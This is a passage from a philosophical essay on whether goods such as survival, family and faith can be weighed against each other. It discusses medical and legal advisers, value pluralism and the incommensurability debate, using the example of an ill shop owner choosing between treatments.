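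Three years later, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) studied a trade-off between survival and speech. For one type of advanced cancer of the larynx, about 60% of patients who had their voice box removed survived for three years, but they lost normal speech. Radiation usually preserved speech, but only 30–40% of patients survived that long. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, and calculated that about a fifth would choose radiation to keep their voices.

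Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in *Speech and Survival* that none of the volunteers had laryngeal cancer, and people often predict badly how they would feel when seriously ill. But *Impact of a Laryngectomy on Quality of Life* (1997) found that the same proportion, 20%, of 46 patients who had had the operation would have accepted a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. Six of the 13 health care providers in that study thought their patients would make this trade, so as a group they underestimated how much patients cared about survival. The sample of providers is very small, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if medical training made people overvalue length of life.

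How a doctor describes the options also affects which one people choose. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil and other colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer. More of them chose surgery when the researchers gave the chance of living than when they gave the equivalent chance of dying. The exact proportions in the two earlier studies are therefore not very reliable, but people very likely still differ in how much survival they would trade away.

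### Clients as bundles of legal interests

The evidence for law and finance is cases and argument, not measurement. Warren Lehman, an American law professor, asked in *The Pursuit of a Client's Interest* (1979) how lawyers respond when clients bring them important life decisions. He worried that lawyers attribute standard aims to clients, such as saving money, and then advise them as if those aims were the clients' own.

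Katherine Kruse developed a similar criticism in *Beyond Cardboard Clients in Legal Ethics* (2010). When philosophers took up legal ethics in the 1970s, they mostly asked whether lawyers may do things for clients that would otherwise be wrong. To sharpen the problem, they imagined clients who wanted only to win as much as the law allowed. Kruse calls these "cardboard clients". She argues that real clients seldom have such simple aims, because their legal problems are mixed up with relationships, loyalties and fears. In her view, a more common failing is "legal objectification", in which a lawyer treats the client as a bundle of legal interests. She wants lawyers to be loyal to the client's values instead.

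Suppose the boy's aunt offers not to contest the guardianship if the shop owner shares his care with her. A lawyer who thinks only of legal rights may tell the shop owner to refuse, because she would probably win in court and keep sole guardianship. But the shop owner is ill, she may want the boy to grow up close to his aunt, and a courtroom fight could make that impossible. The advice would be bad even if the lawyer was right that she would win.

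Neither author counted how often lawyers give advice like this. It can also be reasonable for a lawyer to start with legal rights, because a client can usually give up a right later but often can't recover one after giving it up. Many clients go to a lawyer to have their legal position protected while they think about everything else. The lawyer goes wrong by pressing a client to insist on a right after she has said what she would lose by doing so.

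### Cowan v Scargill

Judges have sometimes had to decide whether one good should come first. The best-known English example is *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), a dispute over the coal miners' pension fund. Five of the fund's ten trustees came from the National Coal Board and five from the miners' union, including the union's president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its overseas investments, sold its existing ones when the time was right, and avoided industries that competed with coal.

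Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them. He held that trustees must act in the beneficiaries' best interests, which normally means their best financial interests when the trust exists to provide financial benefits. Many of the beneficiaries had retired or were miners' widows, so a healthy coal industry might do little for them. But Megarry accepted that benefits could be non-financial. If all the beneficiaries were adults who strongly disapproved of alcohol, for example, they might not be better off with a larger pension from investments in breweries.

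Later law has given trustees more discretion. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, concluded that pension trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that the members share it and there is no risk of significant financial harm to the fund. Charities have even more freedom, since they exist for purposes other than making money. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court allowed two charities to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even though this might reduce their returns.

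The 1985 rule is a poor example of specialists giving too much weight to their own field. A pension trustee acts for thousands of people and can't ask each of them what matters most. If the trustee invests for the best return, a member who cares about the coal industry can still spend some of the pension on supporting it. The shop owner's financial adviser can ask her what matters most, so the rule does not justify advising her as if she wanted only money.

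### Why would an adviser favour their own field?

Fees may well add to the bias, since a surgeon paid for each operation has a reason to recommend operations, but there must also be another cause. The veterans' hospitals pay their doctors salaries, and most of the urologists whom Scherr and colleagues recorded were trainees, yet they still recommended active treatment about three times as often as surveillance. (Trainees need operations to practise on, so they may have had another kind of interest.) Delaney and colleagues also cite surveys in which urologists and radiation oncologists differed over which treatment they would choose for *themselves*, even though no one earns a fee from their own operation.

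Training probably matters. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a doctor recommending surveillance fell by about 3% with each year in practice. If that rate holds over a career, a doctor with twenty more years in practice than a colleague has little more than half the colleague's odds of recommending it. Older doctors trained when active treatment was the norm, which may have shaped their view of the evidence, their priorities, or both.

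Doctors and patients can both self-select. People who already believe in surgery may be more likely to become surgeons. Patients who want radiation may ask to see a radiation oncologist, and *The Effect of Selection and Referral Biases* notes that referrals for radiation depend partly on the patient's preference. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support* cites a study of 85,088 men in which the type of specialist a man saw was strongly associated with his treatment, but part of that association may come from men choosing their specialist. Delaney and colleagues' recordings are more convincing because the same men saw both specialists.

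A doctor may think a patient is more likely to sue if his cancer spreads during surveillance than if an operation ends his sex life. Fear of being sued would then push both urologists and radiation oncologists towards active treatment, so it can't explain why they disagree with each other. None of these studies measured this fear.

Attention is the explanation that fits overweighting best. People tend to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman called the "focusing illusion" in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). They asked large samples of students in the American Midwest and southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or how satisfied someone like them would be in one of the two regions. Midwesterners and Californians were equally satisfied on average, but students in both places predicted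 that Californians would be happier. When they compared the regions, they thought about obvious differences such as the weather and gave these more weight than people do when judging their own lives.

An oncologist who compares two treatments may make the same mistake. The obvious difference between the shop owner's options is a year of expected survival, and her oncologist works with survival figures every day. While the oncologist is looking at those figures, the extra year may seem to matter more than it will to the shop owner when she is living with or without her grandson. Her lawyer may give the hearing too much weight in the same way. This is an inference, because Schkade and Kahneman studied students, not professional advisers. It also applies only to conflicts between goods. Urologists and radiation oncologists both concentrate on the cancer, so the illusion could lead both to overweight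 survival, but it can't explain why one group prefers surgery and the other does not.

### Which findings show overweighting?

The surveys of urologists and radiation oncologists and the recordings of men who saw both show mainly that specialists read the facts differently. A better trial, or a doctor with no stake in either treatment, could in principle correct that without anyone asking the patient what he values. The figures on chemotherapy and dementia are better evidence that specialists give too much weight to their own field, because they concern how much a good matters to patients, and the doctors err in favour of survival. But these figures record what doctors believe about patients, and a doctor with a mistaken belief may still listen to an individual patient.

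In the findings on mastectomy and laryngectomy, by contrast, doctors and other providers overestimated how much patients cared about keeping a breast or a voice. The medical studies give more support to Veatch's claim that doctors often don't know how a patient would balance different goods than to the charge that doctors always put their own good first. The two problems need different remedies. If doctors always overweighted survival by the same amount, patients could discount their advice accordingly. But when doctors err in both directions, a patient can't tell which way to correct without working out her own priorities.

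## Does a life contain many kinds of good or only one?

To set her own priorities, the shop owner would have to weigh a fifth year of life against her grandson's company and the pilgrimage. Philosophers disagree about what she would be weighing. Value monists think there is one ultimate good, such as pleasure, and that other things are good only because they contribute to it. For them, the extra year, her grandson's company and the pilgrimage are three sources of the same good. Value pluralists think there are several ultimate goods, which can't be reduced to one another or to some more basic good.

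Having four advisers does not prove that her life contains more than one kind of good, because health, money and a court case would compete for her time and savings even if all three were only means to a pleasant life.

### What do pluralists claim?

Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are good. A hedonist thinks friendship, music and money are all good because they bring pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls this kind of view "non-foundational" pluralism, in which people choose between many goods that all contribute to one more basic value. Foundational pluralists make the stronger claim that there are several values at the most basic level.

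The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that affection between people and the appreciation of beauty are each good in themselves, whether or not they bring pleasure. But he also thought that goodness is a single property, which different things have in different amounts. In *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, Tucker calls this view weak pluralism, because several features can make a thing good but there is only one kind of goodness. Strong pluralists believe that there are several kinds of goodness, that a friendship and a discovery are good in different ways, and that there is no general goodness that one could have more of than the other.

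A weak pluralist can tell the shop owner to choose whichever treatment brings the most goodness into her life, even though that goodness comes from several sources. Tucker argues that a strong pluralist can't give this advice, because nobody can maximise values that have no common scale.

Tucker counts Isaiah Berlin and Michael Stocker as strong pluralists. Berlin is also associated with the political view that governments should leave people free to pursue different values, but someone could accept that view for other reasons. Bernard Williams is close to Berlin and Stocker, although he thought people could rationally weigh two considerations without using a third to measure them. W. D. Ross is closer to Moore on this question. He listed four kinds of good, including knowledge and virtue, and held that they share the property of goodness. His better-known pluralism is about duties, which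 he thought had nothing in common.

Philosophers disagree about whether John Stuart Mill recognised one basic good or more. He was a hedonist, but he held that intellectual pleasures are better in kind than bodily ones and can outweigh any quantity of them. His test was that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who has experienced both. If these judges detect a difference that exists independently of their preference, Mill seems to have had two basic goods, whereas if their preference makes one pleasure better, he had only one, which is being preferred by experienced judges. Moore read Mill as a pluralist. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, leans towards calling him a monist, since Mill would presumably say that both kinds of pleasure are good simply because they are pleasures.

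Pluralism differs from relativism. A relativist thinks that what is good depends on the standards of a person or a culture, but a pluralist can hold that friendship and knowledge are good for everyone and that a culture that despised both would be mistaken. Even if the shop owner's life contains several goods, some ways of weighing them may be more correct than others.

Saying that all these goods are parts of well-being does not make someone a monist either. "Well-being" may just be a name for the group, as "furniture" is a name for tables and chairs. *Monism and pluralism* (Lin, 2015) offers a better test. A monist believes that whenever two things are basically good for a person (good in themselves, and not because of some more basic good they contain), the explanation is the same for both. Suppose a man enjoys his morning coffee and learns something from the newspaper. If the coffee is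 good for him because it is pleasant and the learning because it is knowledge, there are two explanations. Putting both in a category called "pleasure or knowledge" would not explain why either is good.

### Which goods might be basic?

The most direct argument for pluralism is that more than one thing seems good in itself. Ross asked readers to imagine two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure can't be the only good. He then held virtue equal and varied the pleasure to show that pleasure is good too.

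Ross was asking what makes a universe good, but the shop owner wants to know what makes her own life go well. Heathwood thinks the argument is probably weaker for her question, because many people feel that nothing can be good for a person who would never care about it. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, tries to meet this worry with a list of six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Each partly consists in a positive attitude, so on this view a person who is indifferent to everything on the list can't have a good life. Nobody can have a friend, for example, without caring about someone.

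Fletcher also explains how to check whether such a list is missing something, which is to imagine two people with identical amounts of every good on it and then give one of them the extra thing. If that person now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list, or it may already be covered by another good on it. For example, Fletcher suggests that knowledge seems good for people only where it is an achievement or an exercise of virtue, in which case listing it separately would count it twice.

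None of the shop owner's four spheres is on Fletcher's list of six goods. Her pilgrimage might count as an achievement, but health, money and legal security seem to be means to those goods or conditions for having them. A pluralist therefore need not think that each of the four advisers is protecting an ultimate good. Other pluralists disagree with Fletcher, and Martha Nussbaum's longer list includes life and health.

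Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that there must be at least two basic goods, one that benefits people only while they are feeling pleasure and another that can benefit them when they are not. For instance, reaching the shrine might be good for the shop owner even if she arrives exhausted and in pain. Lin directs the argument at hedonists who have adjusted their theory to cope with Nozick's experience machine. But the machine is a problem for hedonism, not for every kind of monism. Desire theorists are usually monists too, and they can say that people in the machine are badly off because they want real friends and real achievements and have neither.

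### Why regret the smaller good?

Even if the shop owner is right to choose the milder treatment, she may still regret the lost year. Williams and Stocker thought that such regret can be reasonable and that monists can't explain it. If only the amount of one good matters, the better option seems to lack nothing that the worse one would have supplied. In Heathwood's example, someone who wisely chooses a large chocolate milkshake has no reason to regret missing out on the medium one. Stocker's example is a choice between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach makes for a better day, the person who goes there misses some understanding that extra sunshine doesn't replace.

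Thomas Hurka replied that the two examples differ in another way. As Hooker (1996) explains in a commentary on Hurka's article, the greater good sometimes includes the lesser and sometimes does not. The large milkshake includes everything in the medium one. But if you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another, the ten do not include the five, so after choosing the ten you can regret that the first person got nothing. Hurka (1996) applies the same idea to one person's pleasures. Someone who chooses eating bagels over the smaller pleasure of a philosophical discussion can regret missing the discussion, because the bagels don't include it, even if pleasure is the only good in either. Hurka adds that the regret should be in proportion to what was lost, and so weaker than the satisfaction with what was gained.

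Stocker (1996) thought that Hurka's monist was really a pluralist. He saw no reason to regret watching the film *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street when he could have had the same pleasure on 83rd Street. For him, a difference between two pleasures justifies regret only if it is a difference in value. He described a parent who has to give most of their free time to a sick child and regrets having so little left for the child's brother. In Stocker's view, each child matters separately, and anyone who accepts that accepts more than one value.

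Hurka answered that Stocker was making it true by definition that only pluralists can allow regret. He also pointed out that an argument about who gets the pleasure does not apply when one person is choosing between two pleasures of their own, as the shop owner is. Hurka's argument seems stronger here. People usually want particular things, such as a walk to a certain shrine, and a hedonist can agree that a year of ordinary pleasures would not contain that walk. The shop owner's regret shows that her options differ in kind, but not that they are good for different reasons.

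Some monists offer a simpler explanation, that people regret having to choose at all. Heathwood doubts this, because a customer usually can't have both milkshakes either, yet nobody regrets missing out on the medium one.

Hurka himself believes in a moderate number of basic goods, not just one. He objects only to using regret as proof of them.

### Can enough of one good make up for another?

The shop owner might say that no amount of money would make up for losing her grandson. James Griffin claimed more generally that informed people rank a certain amount of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low level. Pluralists take such discontinuities as evidence that the goods differ in kind, because if they were the same kind, enough of the lesser good should outweigh the greater.

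Monists usually reply that the lesser good has diminishing value. Suppose pleasure is the only ultimate good, the first doughnut gives a person one unit of it, and each further doughnut gives half as much as the one before. The total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …,

which gets closer and closer to 2 but never reaches it. If an afternoon with her grandson gives the shop owner 3 units, no number of doughnuts can outweigh it, although both are good only for their pleasure. Money may work similarly. Once she has paid for the hospital and secured the boy's future, another 10,000 euros will do much less for her than the first 10,000 did.

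Griffin did not think this covered every case. He thought he might want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even if the other never lost its appeal. That can't happen if each extra unit of the second thing adds the same positive amount to a single total, because enough units would eventually outweigh the first. But Griffin's view may not support pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism* classify him as a monist, for whom the one basic value is the fulfilment of informed desire, and people's desires may just have this pattern. His monism depends on what "informed" means. If a desire counts only when its object is worth wanting, then the value of fulfilling it depends partly on the worth of the object, and many different objects may be worth wanting.

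Discontinuity can also be awkward for pluralists. Lin (2024), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, considers a person who never feels any pleasure and spends two years in unrelenting agony. There seems to be a limit to how well such a life could go. Yet if knowledge, say, is a separate basic good, enough of it could apparently raise the life past any limit. The pluralist could say that the value of extra knowledge levels off, as the monist said of doughnuts. The discontinuity in these examples comes from how much each further unit adds, which doesn't depend on whether there is one ultimate good or several.

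### The case for a single good

According to Blum, monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy, but only a few contemporary authors defend it as a general theory of value. It has more support as a theory of well-being, since most hedonists and desire theorists are monists about well-being.

Monists often appeal to simplicity. They ask why Fletcher's list contains those six goods and no others. If the six have something in common that makes them good, that is the real good and Fletcher is a monist. If they don't, he has left something unexplained. Fletcher replies that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that a hedonist can't say why pleasure is good either. This seems right, although a hedonist leaves one such fact unexplained and Fletcher leaves six. As the philosopher Patricia Marino argues, having fewer principles doesn't make a theory better if there really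 are several values.

Comparison is a more serious problem for pluralists. A hedonist can tell the shop owner that the better treatment is the one that would give her more pleasure over the rest of her life. She may find that hard to predict, but she knows what she is comparing. Fletcher, like the list theorists Hawkins complained about, doesn't rank his six goods, so she can't use his list to decide whether to give up an achievement for a friendship. Many pluralists say that a wise person can judge such cases without measuring anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the problem unsolved unless they also explain how the judgement works.

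Monists can also recommend that people think like pluralists. Moral philosophers distinguish the standard that makes a choice right from the method a person should use to choose. Someone who always tries to get the most pleasure may well end up with less. The shop owner would probably enjoy her grandson's company less if she kept checking how much she was enjoying it. A hedonist could therefore advise her to care about him for his own sake and to treat his upbringing, her faith and her health as separate aims. Pursuing them separately would be a rule of thumb for getting more pleasure.

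This may also explain why pluralism seems true to so many people. If gaining knowledge nearly always brings pleasure, they could come to believe that knowledge is good in itself. Heathwood advises monists to use such explanations with care, because a similar one might undermine the belief that pleasure is good.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

Economists have tested whether people's choices follow their predictions about their own happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave pairs of imaginary options to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One pair compared a job paying $80,000 a year, with time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night, to a job paying $140,000, with time for only six. The researchers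 asked which option people would choose and which would give them a happier or, in some versions, a more satisfying life. Some people answered both questions and others only one.

On average the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Predicted happiness or satisfaction was by far the best single predictor of choice, but people also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. When one option offered more money, they were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. The answers agreed least often in scenarios that resembled decisions the students considered important in their own lives.

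An imaginary choice has no consequences, so the same economists then studied a real one. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The students had deliberated for months, and the matching system gave them good reason to rank the programmes honestly. Each student rated their top four programmes on nine features, such as prestige and expected stress, and predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be in each. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature had in the rankings and in the predictions.

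The weights differed considerably between the rankings and the predictions. Prestige and the programme's desirability for the student's partner counted for more in the rankings than in any of the predictions, while social life during the training counted for less. The students made their predictions soon after ranking the programmes, which may have led them to give matching answers, so the true differences could be larger. Predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than predictions of happiness did.

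Wanting to be happy is also different from wanting as much happiness as possible. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of the people surveyed would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, but that the ideal level of happiness varies between cultures. It tends to be highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

These studies are good evidence that people don't choose only for their own happiness, at least as surveys measure it, but much weaker evidence that well-being contains several basic goods. A student who picks a worse programme for a partner's sake may be making a sacrifice out of love, in which case the choice would be little evidence of what is good for the student. People can also choose against their own good. Stocker, though a pluralist, pointed out that a convinced hedonist might be drawn to the less pleasant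 of two options because it was more unusual, without thinking it any better. Desire theorists would also expect results like these, because if the one ultimate good is getting what you want, a student who wants prestige more than happiness does well to choose prestige.

The 83% agreement does not prove monism either. An option that brings more purpose, more control and a happier family will often make the person choosing it happier too, so someone who valued all four separately would usually make the same choice as a hedonist.

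### One ultimate good, badly measured

A monist can still object to the shop owner's doctor. Suppose pleasure is the only ultimate good, and score each year of her life by its pleasure minus its pain. If she has the intensive treatment, the first six months are miserable, at a rate of −4 a year. The other four and a half years score 4 each, because she has lost her grandson and never makes the pilgrimage. If she has the milder treatment, she gets four years at 5 each. The totals are

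intensive: (0.5 × −4) + (4.5 × 4) = 16

milder: 4 × 5 = 20.

The milder treatment is better for her even when pleasure is the only good counted, although she lives one year less. The doctor went wrong by counting years, which are a poor proxy for pleasure in her case.

Asking her to predict her own happiness would be better, but her prediction is also a proxy. It could be wrong, and it may depend on whether the doctor asks about happiness or satisfaction.

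## Can goods of different kinds be ranked against each other?

Suppose the shop owner knew exactly how her life would go under each treatment, including how the fifth year would go, who would bring up her grandson and what the pilgrimage would be like. She might still be unable to say which treatment was better for her. Some philosophers think that in cases like this neither option is better and the two aren't equally good either. Others think that one option is always at least as good as the other, whether or not anyone can tell which.

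### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that you can't compare health with family may only mean that the two have no common unit. A two-foot stick is exactly twice as long as a one-foot stick, but nobody can say exactly how many months with a grandson a pilgrimage is worth. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea that some goods lack a common unit to Aristotle, who denied that money could measure everything of value.

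The other two claims are about particular options, and philosophers use the words for them inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. It calls them incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", specifies how two things compare, while "not better than" leaves that open. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, incommensurable options are always incomparable. If there is a fourth, as Chang believes, incommensurable options may still be comparable.

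People can often rank things that have no common unit. Chang points out in *Hard Choices* (2017) that a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both.

Pluralism doesn't entail any of the three claims. Suppose friendship and knowledge were the only two basic goods, and a year of close friendship always added exactly as much to a life as three years of study. Pluralism would be true, but the two goods would have a common unit, and anyone with the facts could rank every life. Few pluralists believe in such a fixed ratio. The strong pluralists whom Tucker describes deny that there is a common scale of goodness, but they need a further argument for that, because several basic goods can share a scale.

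Monists may have the same problem. Derek Parfit thought that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in length and intensity, there are no precise truths about which is worse. If he was right, even a hedonist might be unable to rank six months of harsh treatment against a few days of agony.

### When the options are very unequal

Goods of different kinds are sometimes comparable. The intensive treatment would plainly be worse for the shop owner than the milder one if it gave her one extra day of life but made her lose guardianship of her grandson. It would plainly be better if she gained twenty years and missed only a single afternoon with him. So she can rank some amounts of life against some amounts of her grandson's company.

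The Swedish philosopher Erik Carlson (2003) similarly suggests that a very successful career as a stuntman might be clearly better for someone than a very poor career as a philosopher, and that a very successful career as a philosopher might be clearly better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Perhaps only careers that are about equally successful in their own fields cannot be compared.

This rules out the claim that health and family, or work and religion, can never be weighed against each other. It doesn't help the shop owner much, because her options are not so unequal.

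### The small-improvement argument

The usual case for incommensurable options is the small-improvement argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagined a person who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist, with equal talent for both and an equal chance of success.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse for this person than the musical one.
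2. The same legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one. By step 3 it isn't, so the original careers are not equally good.
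5. The original careers are therefore incommensurable, since neither is better and they are not equally good.

Step 2 is hard to deny. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the general principle behind it, that a thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. The controversy is about steps 1 and 3, which rest on how the careers seem to us.

Suppose the shop owner has thought hard about her two treatments and neither seems better. The distant hospital then takes 100 euros off its bill. If the treatments were equally good for her, the discount should make the distant hospital the better choice, just as a small discount would decide which of two identical pharmacies to use. But she would hardly give up the guardianship and the pilgrimage for 100 euros. So if neither treatment is better, it seems they can't be equally good either.

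The discount alone proves nothing, because it would also make no difference if the milder treatment were much better for her. The argument works only if step 1 is true and neither treatment is in fact better. Her being unable to tell which is better is not enough.

### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz concluded that the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers are incomparable. He did not think this made the choice irrational. There are good reasons for each career, and in his view the person is justified in choosing either.

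Chang objects that people sometimes think about a hard choice for a long time and rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option. If the options were incomparable, she argues, there would be no such conclusion to reach. Raz could answer that these people have found out that their options were comparable.

Chang's chaining argument is harder to answer. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor because he is more creative. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, Mozart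 is also comparable with the sculptor one step up, and so on back to Michelangelo.

The same reasoning applies to the shop owner. If the survival from the intensive treatment were shortened a day at a time until it gave her no longer than the milder one, the milder treatment would clearly be better. If a one-day change can't make comparable treatments incomparable, the two were also comparable at five years.

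Chang concludes that such options are on a par, which means they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She explains this fourth relation by the size and direction of the difference in value between two things. If one is better, the difference favours it, and if they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, there is a difference but it favours neither, as with a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests another way to understand parity. One option is better if you rationally ought to prefer it, and two are on a par if you may rationally prefer either.

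Several philosophers have criticised the chaining argument. One problem is that its key principle resembles a premise in an ancient paradox, that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. Each step sounds right, but together the steps imply that a single grain is a heap. The same problem arises with "better than". If one more day of survival could never change the milder treatment from better to not better, the milder treatment would still be better at five years, and even at fifty. So a small change must at some point end the relation "better than", or at least make it unclear whether it holds. Chang needs a reason to think that a small change can't do the same to comparability.

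### Is it vague which option is better?

The philosopher John Broome thinks we can explain these cases without a fourth relation. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares "better" with "redder". Pure red is redder than a certain reddish orange, but a bluish purple is not. Some colours between red and purple are borderline cases, and looking at them more closely wouldn't settle whether they are redder than the orange. Broome thinks that "better" has borderline cases too, and that other philosophers mistake them for parity or incomparability.

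Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that, leaving everything else aside, the guardianship and the pilgrimage are together worth *w* extra years of life to the shop owner. The intensive treatment then scores 5 and the milder one 4 + *w*. Suppose also that her priorities are too imprecise to give *w* an exact value, and that any figure from 0.5 to 1.5 would be a reasonable way to make them precise. Then neither treatment is definitely better, because the intensive one is better if we set *w* below 1 and the milder one is better if we set it above 1.

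A 100-euro discount, worth one more day of life to her, would raise the intensive treatment's score from 5 to about 5.003. That isn't enough to make it better on every reasonable value of *w*, so the discount doesn't decide between the treatments. An extra year of life would raise the score to 6, and the milder treatment never scores more than 5.5, so the intensive treatment would be definitely better. The model therefore explains why large improvements decide the matter when small ones don't.

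On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because steps 1 and 3 are too strong. It is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the intensive treatment is better.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument that would have ruled out parity and incomparability altogether. It depended on his collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is unclear whether Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y has the advantage, and any advantage should be enough to make it better.

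Suppose that some versions of the intensive treatment were definitely neither better nor worse than the milder one, and definitely not equal to it. With enough extra survival, the intensive treatment would eventually become definitely better. It is hard to believe that one exact day would make the difference, so for some versions it would be unclear whether they were better. The milder treatment would definitely not be better than any of these versions. But by the collapsing principle, they would then all be definitely better than the milder treatment, which contradicts the claim that this was unclear. Broome concluded that options are never definitely incommensurable in this way.

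Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious. In his counterexample, Alf and Beth are philosophers who are equally good in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is the better speaker. It may be unclear whether speaking well makes someone a better philosopher, and so whether Alf is better than Beth. Because Beth is definitely not better than Alf, the principle nevertheless implies that Alf is definitely better than Beth.

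A different example, by Luke Elson, has convinced Broome that the principle isn't always true, but he still thinks it is some evidence for his view. He has also added an argument about gradual change. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. As the journey becomes safer, the case for leaving gradually gets stronger. Vagueness explains this easily, because more and more of the reasonable ways of making "better" precise favour leaving. It would be harder to explain why the case kept improving within a range where leaving was definitely not better, staying was definitely not better and the two were definitely not equally good. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive.

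In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without the collapsing principle. Everyone has to accept that comparisons such as "balder than" are sometimes vague, because there is no exact rate at which thicker hair makes up for fewer hairs. "Better for her" is probably vague in the same way. Anyone who wants to add a new kind of relation should therefore show that vagueness can't explain these comparisons.

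Chang thinks vagueness can't explain hard choices. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald and little depends on it. But the shop owner would not feel she had solved her problem by picking a value for *w* at random. For Chang, a hard choice leaves a real question open even after we have listed all the permissible ways of using the word "better". This is the most serious objection to the vagueness view, though it may rely too much on examples such as baldness, where little is at stake. Good careers and just laws have borderline cases too, and people argue about those in earnest.

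### Is one option always at least as good?

Economists usually assume completeness, which means that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that something like this is part of the logic of words such as "better". If someone told you that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, you would infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would be a mistake if the papers could be incommensurable, yet it seems valid whatever we are comparing.

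Their other main argument starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose two careers as a clarinettist differ only by ten dollars a year, and the better-paid one is just good enough to count as a good career while the other just misses. If small-improvement arguments work in general, there should be some legal career that is incommensurable with both. If that legal career is good, it must be better than the clarinet career that isn't good. If it isn't good, the good clarinet career must be better than it. Either way, the legal career can't be incommensurable with both.

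A defender of incommensurability could say that no legal career is incommensurable with two clarinet careers on either side of that line. But the ten dollars seem no more decisive there than anywhere else. The better reply is to reject the principle that a career that qualifies as good must be better than one that doesn't. One career might just qualify because of its freedom while another just fails to despite its security, and it isn't obvious that the first is better overall. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson 2024) also replies to the arguments from this principle and maintains that incomparability is possible. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues draw further controversial conclusions from comparability and acknowledge that critics may treat these as more reasons to reject it.

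Dorr and his co-authors also doubt that ordinary speakers mean "equally good" as strictly as the small-improvement argument requires. The chair of a hiring committee might call two candidates' CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that a single extra term of teaching would then have made one of them better. The argument may be persuasive because it switches from this loose sense to a stricter one partway through.

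The obvious objection to complete comparability is that it seems to require an exact exchange rate between a pilgrimage and a month of life. Dorr and his co-authors accept that there is such a rate, but think it is vague what the rate is. They compare this to the odd but familiar thought that a single cent could make the difference between a good career and one that isn't. Their position is therefore close to Broome's, since they hold that one treatment is at least as good as the other for the shop owner, but that there may be no definite answer as to which.

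Other defenders of comparability, including Donald Regan, think there is a definite answer but we sometimes don't know it. Their view also explains why the discount makes no difference. If the shop owner's comparison of the two treatments could be off by thousands of euros, 100 euros shouldn't change her mind.

Chang replies that people can be stuck even when they have all the information. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You can hardly be ignorant of how they taste to you. The argument is strong for desserts but much weaker for medical choices. The shop owner has never lived through either of her possible futures, and seriously ill people are bad at predicting their feelings. Ignorance is almost certainly part of her difficulty, though perhaps not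 all of it.

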